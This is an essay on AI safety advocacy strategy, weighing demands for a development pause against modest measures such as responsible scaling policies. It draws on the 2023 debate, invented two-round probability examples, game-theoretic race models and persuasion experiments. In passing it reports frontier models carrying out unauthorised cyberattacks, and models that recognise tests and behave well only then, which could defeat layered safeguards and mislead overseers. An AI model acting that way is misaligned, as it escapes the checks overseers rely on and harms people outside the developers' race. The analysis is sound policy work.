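# Demanding strong AI safety measures early, or accommodating the industry's pace

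## The choice safety advocates face

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI systems, called frontier models. Many researchers and some of these companies' chief executives think such systems could do catastrophic harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. AI safety advocates want developers to take more precautions than they do today, and have to decide how much to ask for and when.

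A strong ask is a demand that would be very burdensome for developers to meet, such as a pause in development or proof of safety before training begins. A modest ask stays close to what developers already do or would accept, such as publishing a safety policy. Accommodation means fitting demands to what the industry will accept at its present pace. Advocates who take this approach usually hope for incremental governance, which starts with weak or voluntary rules and tightens them in steps.

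Advocates who ask for more than companies or legislators will accept may be refused, and may also lose goodwill, making those groups less receptive to a smaller request the next year. If advocates ask only for what is acceptable now, they may get all of it, but adequate rules may still arrive too late.

Leahy and Gabe, who campaign for a stop to the race towards human-level AI, describe people who privately agree with them but hold back for fear of refusal. These people think a stop would be best, but that nobody will agree to one because it lies outside the Overton window (the range of policies that mainstream politics currently takes seriously). They also think that anyone who endorses a stop will lose credibility on the measures that could pass, so they ask for those measures and are tactical about what they say on a stop. Leahy and Gabe call this lying. A commenter on their post replied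 that a person can want a minimum wage of $20 and campaign for $15 because $15 could pass, without deceiving anyone, provided they don't hide that they want $20. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the tactic works.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon. They noted that societies took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI decades could be too long. But their comparison only covers preparations that somebody actually makes. If a legislature rejects a demand for early preparation, society is as unprepared as before and the advocates have lost goodwill. The danger of acting late is therefore not enough to justify strong demands. Advocates also need to know how likely each demand is to succeed and how it would affect the next one.

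### Who asks, and of whom

Researchers ask for safety measures mostly in papers and open letters. Campaign groups hold street protests. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported protests by the group PauseAI on 21 October 2023 and announced another for 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the British government was about to hold its AI Safety Summit. Safety staff at AI companies ask their management for measures and sometimes draft the policy themselves. Legislators propose measures in bills.

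By late 2026, chief executives were also asking for strong safety measures. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Congress on 30 November to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators within AI companies, and let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. A day later, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported safety experts' objection that his proposal would still allow dangerous progress. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people across most fields) and pause advanced development until federal safeguards exist.

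Safety advocates address companies, governments and the public, and a demand that offends a company may please voters. After the 2026 midterm elections, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and that nearly 80% of Republicans agree. Yet President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, a strong bill would need eleven Republican senators and up to forty Republican representatives, even if every Democrat voted for it. Wiblin thought that some narrower measures, such as making companies protect their models from theft by China, might attract 70 to 90 senators.

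People who tell pollsters they want AI safety rules don't necessarily want a pause, but pollsters do find support for stronger measures when they ask about them directly. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov and the campaign group Control AI, which had an interest in the answer, found that 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. The White House has ruled out even mandatory licensing before new models come out, a demand well short of a ban, in Executive Order 14409, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* noted.

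### From a published policy to a pause

Roughly in order of what they would cost a developer, the usual asks are these:

- Publishing a policy: the developer writes down how it tests its models and what it will do about dangerous results.
- Reporting incidents: the developer tells the authorities when a model causes harm or comes close to it.
- Outside audits: people independent of the developer examine its models and its safety work.
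- If-then commitments: the developer promises that if a model gains a given capability, given safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay if they are not.
- Safety cases: the developer presents a structured, checkable argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given use, and so carries the burden of proof.
- Liability: developers and owners answer in law for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.
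- Licensing: developers need the government's permission before they build or release certain systems.
- A pause: developers stop training more capable systems, for a fixed time or until they can show that it is safe to go on.

The order is loose because much depends on the details. An auditor who sees a finished model shortly before release is a small burden on a company. Bengio and colleagues wanted auditors on site from the start of development, with access to the model's inner workings and the right to train it further to bring out hidden abilities, which is much harder for a company to accept.

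If-then commitments require almost nothing of a company when it signs, but could set it back as much as a pause once a model crosses the agreed threshold, assuming the company keeps its word. Bengio and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because requirements that take effect only at capability milestones suit people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. It is also a reason for doubt, because the company must keep its promise when it has the most to gain by breaking it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-month pause is about four times as long.

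Views of which demands are modest also change. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues listed the power to halt development among the measures that governments should prepare for exceptionally capable future systems. Two years later the head of a leading developer asked Congress for a version of that power. This doesn't show that earlier demands for strong measures persuaded him, because the models had also changed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) linked the new urgency partly to unauthorised cyberattacks by frontier models.

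### What one request does to the next

Much of the dispute is about how a company's or legislature's acceptance of a modest safety measure affects the chances of a stronger one later. Acceptance has a step effect if it makes the stronger measure more likely to be accepted, perhaps because inspectors are already in place, early problems with tests have been worked out, or people have grown used to the idea of limits. It has a substitute effect if it makes the stronger measure less likely to be accepted because the issue seems settled.

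Strong asks have effects even when everyone refuses them. A contrast effect occurs when a strong ask makes a modest one look reasonable, and so more likely to be accepted. Researchers who study social movements call a version of this the radical flank effect, and a commenter suggested that Leahy and Gabe were providing such a flank. An alienation effect occurs when a strong ask hardens its target's resistance or discredits the people making it, so that later asks are less likely to succeed.

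These effects can occur together. Regulators might learn how to test models from a published safety policy, while legislators might take the same policy as a sign that they needn't hurry. In that case, the net effect is what counts. Timing also matters, because a substitute effect that wears off after five years does little damage if the danger is twenty years away but a great deal if the danger is three years away.

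The contrast effect benefits the modest ask. Leahy and Gabe complained that Amodei had used responsible scaling policies, the companies' own modest alternative, to present a moratorium as the extreme version of an extreme position. Advocates who make the stronger demand can welcome this effect if they think the modest ask is adequate, but if they think it is a decoy, they have helped it win.

### The split of 2023

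The argument took its present shape in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly, and made smaller requests for auditing, liability and new regulators. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories within about a week, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause.

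In September ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models and is now called METR, proposed a different approach in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A developer would state in a document what level of capability it could handle safely with its present protections, and under what conditions it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until the protections improved. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since development would halt if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise. As an exception, a developer could in some scenarios keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its board, its employees and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe.

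Some supporters of RSPs would have preferred a pause. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI above 10% if developers built it soon on roughly the existing course, and wrote that if it were all up to him, the world would pause. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He doubted that campaigning would produce the pause he wanted. It might produce one that bound only some countries, or one that stopped large training runs while hardware and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would be even faster once the ban lapsed. He saw RSPs as a compromise that people with lower estimates of the risk could also support, and one that would establish the principle that some conditions justify stopping.

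Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), called RSPs "pauses done right". He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask companies to write that condition into their policies. He expected companies to agree to strict terms for models that didn't exist yet, because they give up possible future profits more readily than present ones. Governments would then turn the voluntary commitments into law, which is easier once most developers have signed and only a reckless minority holds out. He also thought political victories increase a movement's influence, whereas others think each request uses some of it up.

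Critics thought that a compromise on the companies' terms would displace regulation. Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, objected that RSPs reverse the usual burden of proof in dangerous industries, because scaling continues until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. He wanted governments to demand evidence of safety first and to cap the computing power used to train any model. Control AI, the campaign group he worked for, tried to stop the Bletchley summit from endorsing RSPs. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* lists as an achievement that the summit's communiqué did not mention scaling policies, though this is the group's own account, and the omission may have had other causes.

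After some readers feared that its proposal would seem to offer RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, METR edited it on 26 October 2023 to reject that reading outright. Karnofsky answered the same worry by arguing that where there is strong political support for rules beyond what companies want, legislators will treat the industry's standard as a minimum. Where there isn't, he argued, an industry standard with a conditional pause is better than nothing. The weakness in his argument is that it takes political support as given. Other participants in the debate replied that support depends partly on what advocates say, and that every respected group that calls a moratorium unrealistic makes one slightly less likely.

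In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, simeon_c (2023) challenged the defence that existing policies were only a first version and would become more ambitious. He asked for an example of this happening within five years in any industry. In aviation, it took decades and repeated crashes. He expected policymakers to accept the weak version because it seemed to involve no trade-off between safety and progress, and to have little time to correct the mistake.

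Hubinger replied beneath the post that he also thought existing RSPs were insufficient, and that this wasn't the real disagreement. He believed enacting them would make better rules easier to pass later, and he expected new opportunities to legislate to come in quick succession as AI became more important to the economy. Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the design of RSPs, took a similar view in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have "significant reservations" about them if he thought they made it harder.

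## When a strong demand beats a modest one: the theory

Simple arithmetic shows how much the choice between a strong and a modest ask depends on whether Hubinger and Christiano were right to expect a step effect. The choice also depends on how likely advocates are to get a second chance and whether a modest measure is worth anything by itself.

### A two-round example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose advocates can make one demand of a legislature now and perhaps another in a few years. The legislature would accept a modest demand with probability 0.6, and the measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. It would accept a strong demand with probability only 0.1, but that measure would cut the risk by 60 points and would include everything in the modest one. On average, either demand would cut the risk by 6 points in the first round, since 0.6 × 10 and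 0.1 × 60 both equal 6.

A second round happens with probability q. It might not happen because politicians have lost interest, or because the catastrophe has come first.

If the first answer has no influence on the second, the two plans are worth the same, so any difference between them has to come from how the first request affects the second. Advocates who open with the modest ask have a 0.6 chance of winning it. The strong measure would then add only 50 points, which contributes 0.6 × 0.1 × 50 = 3. If the legislature refuses the modest ask, the strong measure would add the full 60 points, which contributes 0.4 × 0.1 × 60 = 2.4. The second round is therefore worth 5.4 if it happens, and if q is the chance that it does, the whole plan is worth 6 + 5.4q. For advocates who open with the strong ask, the first round is also worth 0.1 × 60 = 6. They have a 0.9 chance of losing and falling back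 on the modest ask, so their second round is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 if it happens, and their plan is also worth 6 + 5.4q.

The table adds those effects one at a time. If the legislature refuses a modest ask, the strong ask's chance stays at 0.1 throughout.

| Plan | Effect of the first answer | Value of the second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, then strong | Step: acceptance raises the strong ask's chance to 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 + 2.4 = 8.4 | 6 + 8.4q |
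| Modest, then strong | Substitute: acceptance lowers it to 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.02 × 50 + 2.4 = 3 | 6 + 3q |
| Strong, then modest | Contrast: refusal raises the modest ask's chance to 0.8 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 | 6 + 7.2q |
| Strong, then modest | Alienation: refusal lowers it to 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 10 = 3.6 | 6 + 3.6q |

Opening with the modest ask gives both the best and the worst results in the table. Someone who believes the contrast effect is this strong would do better to open modestly only if acceptance would raise the strong ask's chance above 0.16. Someone who expects alienation can accept a fair amount of substitution, because opening modestly is still better as long as the strong ask's later chance doesn't fall below 0.04.

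Every total includes the same 6, so a smaller q shrinks the differences between the plans without changing their order. This doesn't hold if the modest measure does no good.

### If only the strong measure is worth having

Suppose now that the modest measure cuts no risk and the probabilities are unchanged. Opening with it gains nothing in the first round and can only help by improving the strong demand's chances later. Even with the step effect, the plan is worth (0.6 × 0.2 × 60 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 60) × q, or 9.6q.

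Advocates could instead make the strong demand and repeat it if it fails. The first attempt is worth 6. It fails nine times in ten, so a second attempt adds 0.9 × 0.1 × 60 = 5.4 if there is a second round. If q is the probability of a second round, the total is 6 + 5.4q, which is more than 9.6q for every q up to 1. If a second round is certain, the totals are 11.4 and 9.6.

The step effect would have to be much larger to reverse this. If a second round is certain, acceptance of the modest ask would have to raise the strong ask's chance of success from 0.1 to more than 0.25. If a second round has a 50% chance of happening, the strong ask's chance would have to rise to about 0.42.

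The calculation so far assumes that a refusal does not hurt later attempts. If a refusal halves the strong demand's later chance of success to 0.05, the second attempt is worth only 0.9 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.7, and making the strong demand twice yields 6 + 2.7q, where q is the probability of getting another chance. Opening with the modest demand is then better when q exceeds 6/6.9, or about 0.87. So even advocates who see no value in the modest measure may have reason to ask for it first, but only if they are nearly sure of another chance. How sure they are depends on how soon they expect dangerous systems and how fast they think political will can change.

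### Whether risk falls gradually or past a threshold

The two versions of the example correspond to a real disagreement. Karnofsky's case for reducing risk in increments relies on risk falling gradually as developers take more care, so that every modest measure helps. If risk instead stays roughly the same until precautions pass some threshold, a measure that falls short achieves nothing, except perhaps a better position for the next request. Miotti's demand for evidence of safety before training fits this second view better, since someone who expects a system to escape all control would see little value in a published account of how its developer tested it.

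The best support for the gradual view comes from engineering practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describes "defence-in-depth", in which developers and others stack several imperfect safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. It compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together, since none of them stops every infection. If three safeguards each stop half of all attacks and fail independently, only one attack in eight gets through, and a fourth such safeguard halves that again.

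The weak point of layered safeguards is the assumption that they fail independently. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could defeat several safeguards at once if they all rely on test results. Layers probably help more against a criminal seeking instructions for a weapon than against a system that can mislead its overseers. The gradual view may therefore be right about misuse and the threshold view about loss of control, and one advocate could reasonably want modest measures against misuse and strong measures against loss of control.

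Formal models must assume something about how precautions affect risk. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) made a developer's chance of disaster proportional to the share of steps in which it skips safety precautions, so a developer that takes care half the time runs half the risk of one that never does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, combined the two views in a model where two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. The threshold could represent, for example, the state of alignment research or how well institutions have prepared.

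The risk is zero while the leading firm's capabilities stay at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The disaster rate can jump when the leader crosses the threshold, and can then keep rising as the leader moves further past it. Going only part of the way back to the threshold achieves little if the jump accounts for most of the danger, but every step back helps if there is no jump.

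A firm above the threshold stays in danger during a pause, because the models it has already built don't become safer by themselves. The pause has to last until safety catches up, and that time equals the size of the gap divided by the speed of safety progress. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the leader is one year of full-speed development above the threshold and safety advances at half that speed. Closing the gap would take two years, so the six-month pause proposed in the Future of Life Institute's letter would close a quarter of it. If the threshold view is right, a company could therefore accept a very strong demand and still leave most of the danger in place.

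Fudenberg and Koh also asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without any government telling them to. Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster than they would if the firms kept pace with safety. Once the danger outweighs that extra growth, two evenly matched firms at the threshold would both be better off holding back, but they won't necessarily do so. Racing is the only stable outcome when risk is low, and it is no longer stable when risk is high. In between, the same firms facing the same danger might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

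That middle range offers one way for a step effect to work. If firms can hide new capabilities until release, restraint is harder to sustain, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival notices. A rule requiring firms to disclose what they have built internally would burden them far less than a pause, yet could make mutual restraint more likely. Fudenberg and Koh derived this for two firms that lose only their own profits in a disaster, and noted that firms would hold back more readily if they also counted the losses to everyone else.

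### Acting before the evidence is in

So far the example has assumed that advocates know how much good each measure would do. The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people seldom learn this in time to use it. A new technology is fairly easy to control early on, when its harms are unclear. Once it is in wide use, its harms are plain, but changing it is difficult or even impossible. Han and colleagues cite the dilemma as a reason for using models to study AI races, since the data that would settle the question don't exist yet.

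Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. An example of the first danger is laws that decide which models need oversight by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when people run them, which may make those thresholds less effective.

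The evidence is slow to arrive, partly because researchers can't yet reliably explain why a model produces a given output, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it behaves afterwards. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models private. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. AI could therefore reach the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is hard to control, before anybody understands its effects.

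The two-round example can include both sides of the dilemma. Take the case where only the strong measure is worth having and refusal does no harm. Suppose a strong law passed in the first round has an even chance of being badly designed and useable for nothing, and would then block any better version, but by the second round people know how to write a good one. The first attempt is now worth 3 instead of 6, and the modest opening is better when q exceeds about 0.71. Now suppose also that the industry becomes so entrenched between rounds that the strong ask's second-round chances all halve. Asking for the strong measure twice yields 3 + 2.7q, against 4.8q for the modest opening, so it is again better for every q. Anyone who defends a modest start by pointing to uncertainty therefore also has to argue that the industry will still be open to control once the uncertainty has cleared.

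Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. A government can lift a pause, although it may be slow to do so. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) are public. This is a reason for strong measures against irreversible steps, even when the evidence is thin.

Modest measures that produce information have a different advantage, because they can shorten the period of ignorance. Several jurisdictions have adopted transparency and incident-reporting rules that might do this, though Bengio and colleagues judged them too recent to know how useful they are. If-then commitments also depend on good information, because they aren't triggered if the tests miss a dangerous capability.

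### Voluntary commitments in models of AI races

Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory to study when regulating a race would help. In this method, simulated players repeatedly play a game, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well, so successful strategies spread. Here the players are AI developers who meet in pairs and race towards a large prize. In each round, a developer plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs money and moves the developer forward at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and is faster, but the developer may suffer a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

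The baseline model has three strategies:

- Always Safe takes precautions in every round.
- Always Unsafe never takes them.
- Conditionally Safe begins with SAFE and then copies whatever the other developer did in the previous round.

When the race is short, the prize matters far more than anything a developer earns along the way, and the results reduce to two formulas. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer and p the chance of disaster for one that never takes precautions. Two unsafe developers share the prize just as two safe ones do, but they reach it s times as fast and each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both developers therefore do better if both are safe when 1 > s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s.

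For safety to spread by imitation, p has to be higher, because an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize and the safe one gets almost nothing. When these mixed races are included, safe strategies have the advantage only if p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78, which gives three zones:

- Below 0.33, developers take risks and on average do better for it. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.
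- Between 0.33 and 0.78 lies the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. Regulation helps here.
- Above 0.78, in the compliance zone, the danger is enough to make developers careful without any rules.

With more than two developers, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because at least one developer is more likely to cut corners and win. In long races, developers care more about steady earnings than about a distant prize, and safe strategies tend to prevail. In the model, it is then sometimes better to encourage risk.

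Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, found that punishing unsafe moves can slow unsafe developers down but can also go too far. In the innovation zone, an effective punishment that burdens the punisher little makes developers play safe when they would all gain from taking risks. This is over-regulation in the model's sense, and rewards for safe behaviour don't cause it. A regulator could also avoid over-regulation by punishing unsafe moves only in the dilemma zone, but would first have to know the speed advantage and the risk. The data for estimating them are usually missing early in a technology's development, as Han (2023) acknowledged in *Evolutionary game theory*, so the regulator faces the Collingridge dilemma again.

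Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, tried a different rule. Before racing, two developers can agree to play SAFE, and the agreement holds only if both join. A developer that joins and then plays UNSAFE loses speed as a punishment, while one that never joined goes free. The model has five strategies:

- a safe developer that joins agreements but doesn't punish cheats;
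- a safe developer that stays out of agreements;
- a cheat that joins and then plays UNSAFE;
- an open risk-taker that stays out and plays UNSAFE;
- a punisher that joins, plays SAFE with others who join, slows down cheats at some cost to its own speed, and plays UNSAFE if there is no agreement.

This rule sorts developers without anyone needing to measure the risk. At low risk, open risk-takers come to dominate because no one may punish them. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, punishers take over. They race safely with one another, and an open risk-taker can't outpace them because they play SAFE only under an agreement. At higher risk, safe developers that stay out of agreements prevail. Han and colleagues found similar results when an outside institution did the punishing, and also when the developers willing to join played SAFE even without an agreement.

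The punishment has to be effective. In one set of simulations, it cut the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and slowed the punisher by only 0.3. When punishment slowed both equally, the commitments did less good in the dilemma zone and some cheats survived.

These results give only limited support to the voluntary policies that AI companies publish. Developers in the model are free to stay out of an agreement, but those who join are penalised if they break it. An RSP usually doesn't include rival companies or a penalty for breaking it. Han and colleagues said that sanctions were essential and that, in a global race, an international institution would probably have to enforce them. Asking for a body able to slow down a leading AI company is a strong demand. The model therefore supports a modest first request, that developers join voluntarily, combined with a demanding second one, that those who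 join accept penalties for breaking the agreement.

### What the race models leave out

The models' most serious omission is harm to outsiders. They rank outcomes by the sum of the developers' own payoffs, so with a speed advantage of 1.5, corner-cutting counts as desirable even if it carries a 30% chance of disaster. That may be reasonable if the disaster is a failed product. If it could kill people who never entered the race, the innovation zone ought to be smaller, and some of what the models count as over-regulation would be sensible caution. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racing developers share the damage, and the zones stayed the same in short races, but that version still left out harm to bystanders.

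*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, lists two further gaps. Existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all races, although laboratories could also cooperate, for example by using shared safety tests or agreeing to spread extraordinary profits widely. The models also leave out the social context of AI development. They include no voters, legislators, or advocates choosing what to ask for. Although they can show that a binding agreement would change how developers behave, they can't show whether signing a weak agreement would make a legislature more or less willing to pass a strong law.

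People may also behave differently from simulated developers. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants play a race in which UNSAFE moves covered 1.5 steps instead of 1. The more unsafe moves a player made, the greater their risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In the baseline model those two levels of risk fall in different zones, although the zones describe where a population settles after much imitation, not how two people play one game.

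The other player's behavior mattered more. In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, Fernández Domingos and Han found that a player's odds of making an unsafe move were nearly twice as high in the round after the other player made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title implies, because the result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis, and only barely. The researchers also added a strategy that earlier models often left out, which starts with UNSAFE and then copies its rival. In their simulations with strong imitation, this strategy did best at intermediate levels of risk.

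If real developers react to one another in this way, the effect of a demand depends on whom it binds as well as how strong it is. A strict rule for one company could make it fall behind and tempt it to catch up by cutting corners elsewhere, while a milder rule that also bound all its rivals would give none of them that reason to cut corners.

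## Experiments on large requests and radical allies

Since the 1960s, psychologists have run experiments on whether refusing one request makes people more willing to grant the next, and whether granting a small request leads them to grant a bigger one. More recently, researchers have tested how a movement's radicals affect support for its moderates. Most subjects were students, householders or members of online survey panels. Almost none of the experiments concerned AI, but they give some idea of how large the contrast, alienation and step effects might be.

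### Asking for a lot first

In *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance* (Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues, 1975), researchers stopped students at Arizona State University and asked them to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Only 17% agreed. Other students first heard a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After refusing, half agreed to the zoo trip. The experiment had only 72 subjects, but it made the method famous as the door-in-the-face technique.

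Cialdini and his colleagues thought that opening with a large request worked through reciprocity. Someone who drops a large request for a smaller one seems to have made a concession, and the listener feels obliged to make one in return. In a second experiment, a different person made the smaller request and the advantage disappeared. In AI advocacy, one group often asks for a pause and another for audits. If reciprocity explains the effect, a company that has just refused the first group would not feel obliged to concede anything to the second.

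Forty-five years after the original study, Oliver Genschow and his colleagues put the same questions to 410 people on a campus in Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as he wrote in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*.

Across many studies, though, the average effect is much smaller. Feeley, Anker and Aloe (2012), in *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy*, pooled 78 comparisons and found a correlation of 0.126 between hearing the large request first and agreeing to the smaller one. That is roughly the difference between 56% and 44% of people agreeing. The effect on what people then did was too small to distinguish from chance. A later meta-analysis, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, did find an effect on behaviour, but the correlation was only 0.08, against 0.14 for verbal agreement. That gap matters for advocates who want voluntary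 commitments from AI companies, because a company can also agree to something and not do it.

In the last section's two-round example, refusal of the strong ask raised the modest ask's chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.8. A correlation of 0.08 would mean a much weaker contrast effect, raising that chance only to about 0.68. Opening with the modest ask would then be the better plan if its acceptance raised the strong ask's later chance from 0.1 to just over 0.12. In the original example, that chance had to rise above 0.16.

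Even this may overstate the contrast effect, because the two rounds in the example are years apart. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, an older meta-analysis, found that door-in-the-face worked only when the second request came soon after the first, and only for causes that benefit others. So advocates who hope to use a refusal to their advantage should probably have their modest bill ready when the legislature rejects the strong one.

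In negotiation experiments, a more extreme first offer usually pulls the final price towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring, but it can also end the talks. Schweinsberg, Ku and colleagues (2012) found in *Starting high and ending with nothing* that extreme first offers caused offence and that people with little power were more likely to walk away from them. Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique* adds that the tactic may become less effective over time if the other side detects it.

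An AI company or a legislature usually has more power than the advocates who approach it, so on this evidence it should be less likely to walk out of a negotiation. But a buyer and a seller both lose when a sale falls through, while a company that refuses a safety demand carries on as before. The company also hears from the same advocates year after year, which gives it time to notice when they don't expect to get what they ask for.

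### Asking for a little first

The best-known evidence that a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one comes from Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, who named this the foot-in-the-door technique in 1966. They telephoned women in California and asked a few questions about household soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through the women's cupboards to list their household products. Of the women who had answered the first call, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call.

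In their second experiment, they asked householders to put up a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" in the front garden. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request, but 76% agreed if a different researcher had asked them two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half agreed even when the earlier request was to sign a petition on an unrelated subject, keeping California beautiful. Foot-in-the-door therefore worked despite a delay and a change of requester, which makes it a better fit for politics than door-in-the-face.

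As with door-in-the-face, later studies found weaker effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reported an average correlation of 0.17 under the best conditions, and delay made no difference. Reingen and Kernan (1979) tried both techniques with a commercial request for information. Foot-in-the-door did better than door-in-the-face, but compliance did not differ significantly from the control group's.

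The effect also depended on whether the researchers offered an incentive for agreeing to the first request. The usual explanation is that people who help for nothing come to see themselves as helpful and act accordingly, whereas people who receive a reward can attribute their help to it. A company that publishes a safety policy to reassure customers or avoid regulation has such a reward. If that explanation is right, the company has no particular reason to see itself as one that accepts limits, and the policy would do little to prepare it for a stronger demand.

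Foot-in-the-door experiments also leave little room for a substitute effect, because answering questions about soap doesn't make a search of the cupboards seem unnecessary. In public policy, a small measure can seem to make a larger one unnecessary. In *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) ran six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. Participants who could also choose a cheap "nudge", which enrolled households in green energy by default, were less willing to support a carbon tax. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope that they could deal with climate change at little cost. When they told participants how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and participants liked the nudge just as much.

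This is much closer than a garden sign to the argument over responsible scaling policies. It suggests that advocates can ask for a modest measure and limit the substitute effect by saying plainly how little the measure will do. But a company that has just announced a safety policy has a strong incentive to say the policy will do a lot.

### Radical groups and their moderate allies

The sociologist Herbert Haines named the radical flank effect in 1984, after studying donations to American civil rights organisations. According to Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, he found that the rise of more radical Black organisations in the 1960s led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP. The group's summary counts Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the radicals. This seems odd now, but Haines explains in *Radical Flank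 Effects* that how radical a group is depends on how legitimate its aims, language and tactics seem to the outsiders who matter at the time.

Donation data can't establish causation, because donors may have been responding to events that also produced the radical groups. The order of events can also mislead, since radicals sometimes turn to extreme tactics after moderates have begun to win more attention. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) addresses these problems with two online experiments involving 2,772 people in total. Each participant read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, which was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's demands and its tactics separately, which earlier studies had not done.

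In the animal rights experiment, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals. In the climate experiment, it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one. Its members either marched peacefully or did things such as throwing stones and bottles at cars. Average support for the unchanging moderate group came out as follows (the two experiments used different scales, and higher means more support):

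| First group's tactics | First group's demands | Support for moderates: animal rights | Support for moderates: climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful | Radical | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, radical tactics increased support for the moderates by about a seventh of a standard deviation, while radical demands had no significant effect. The first two rows matter most for AI advocates, because groups that call for a pause mostly campaign peacefully. In those rows, support for the moderates was slightly higher when the peaceful group made radical demands, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

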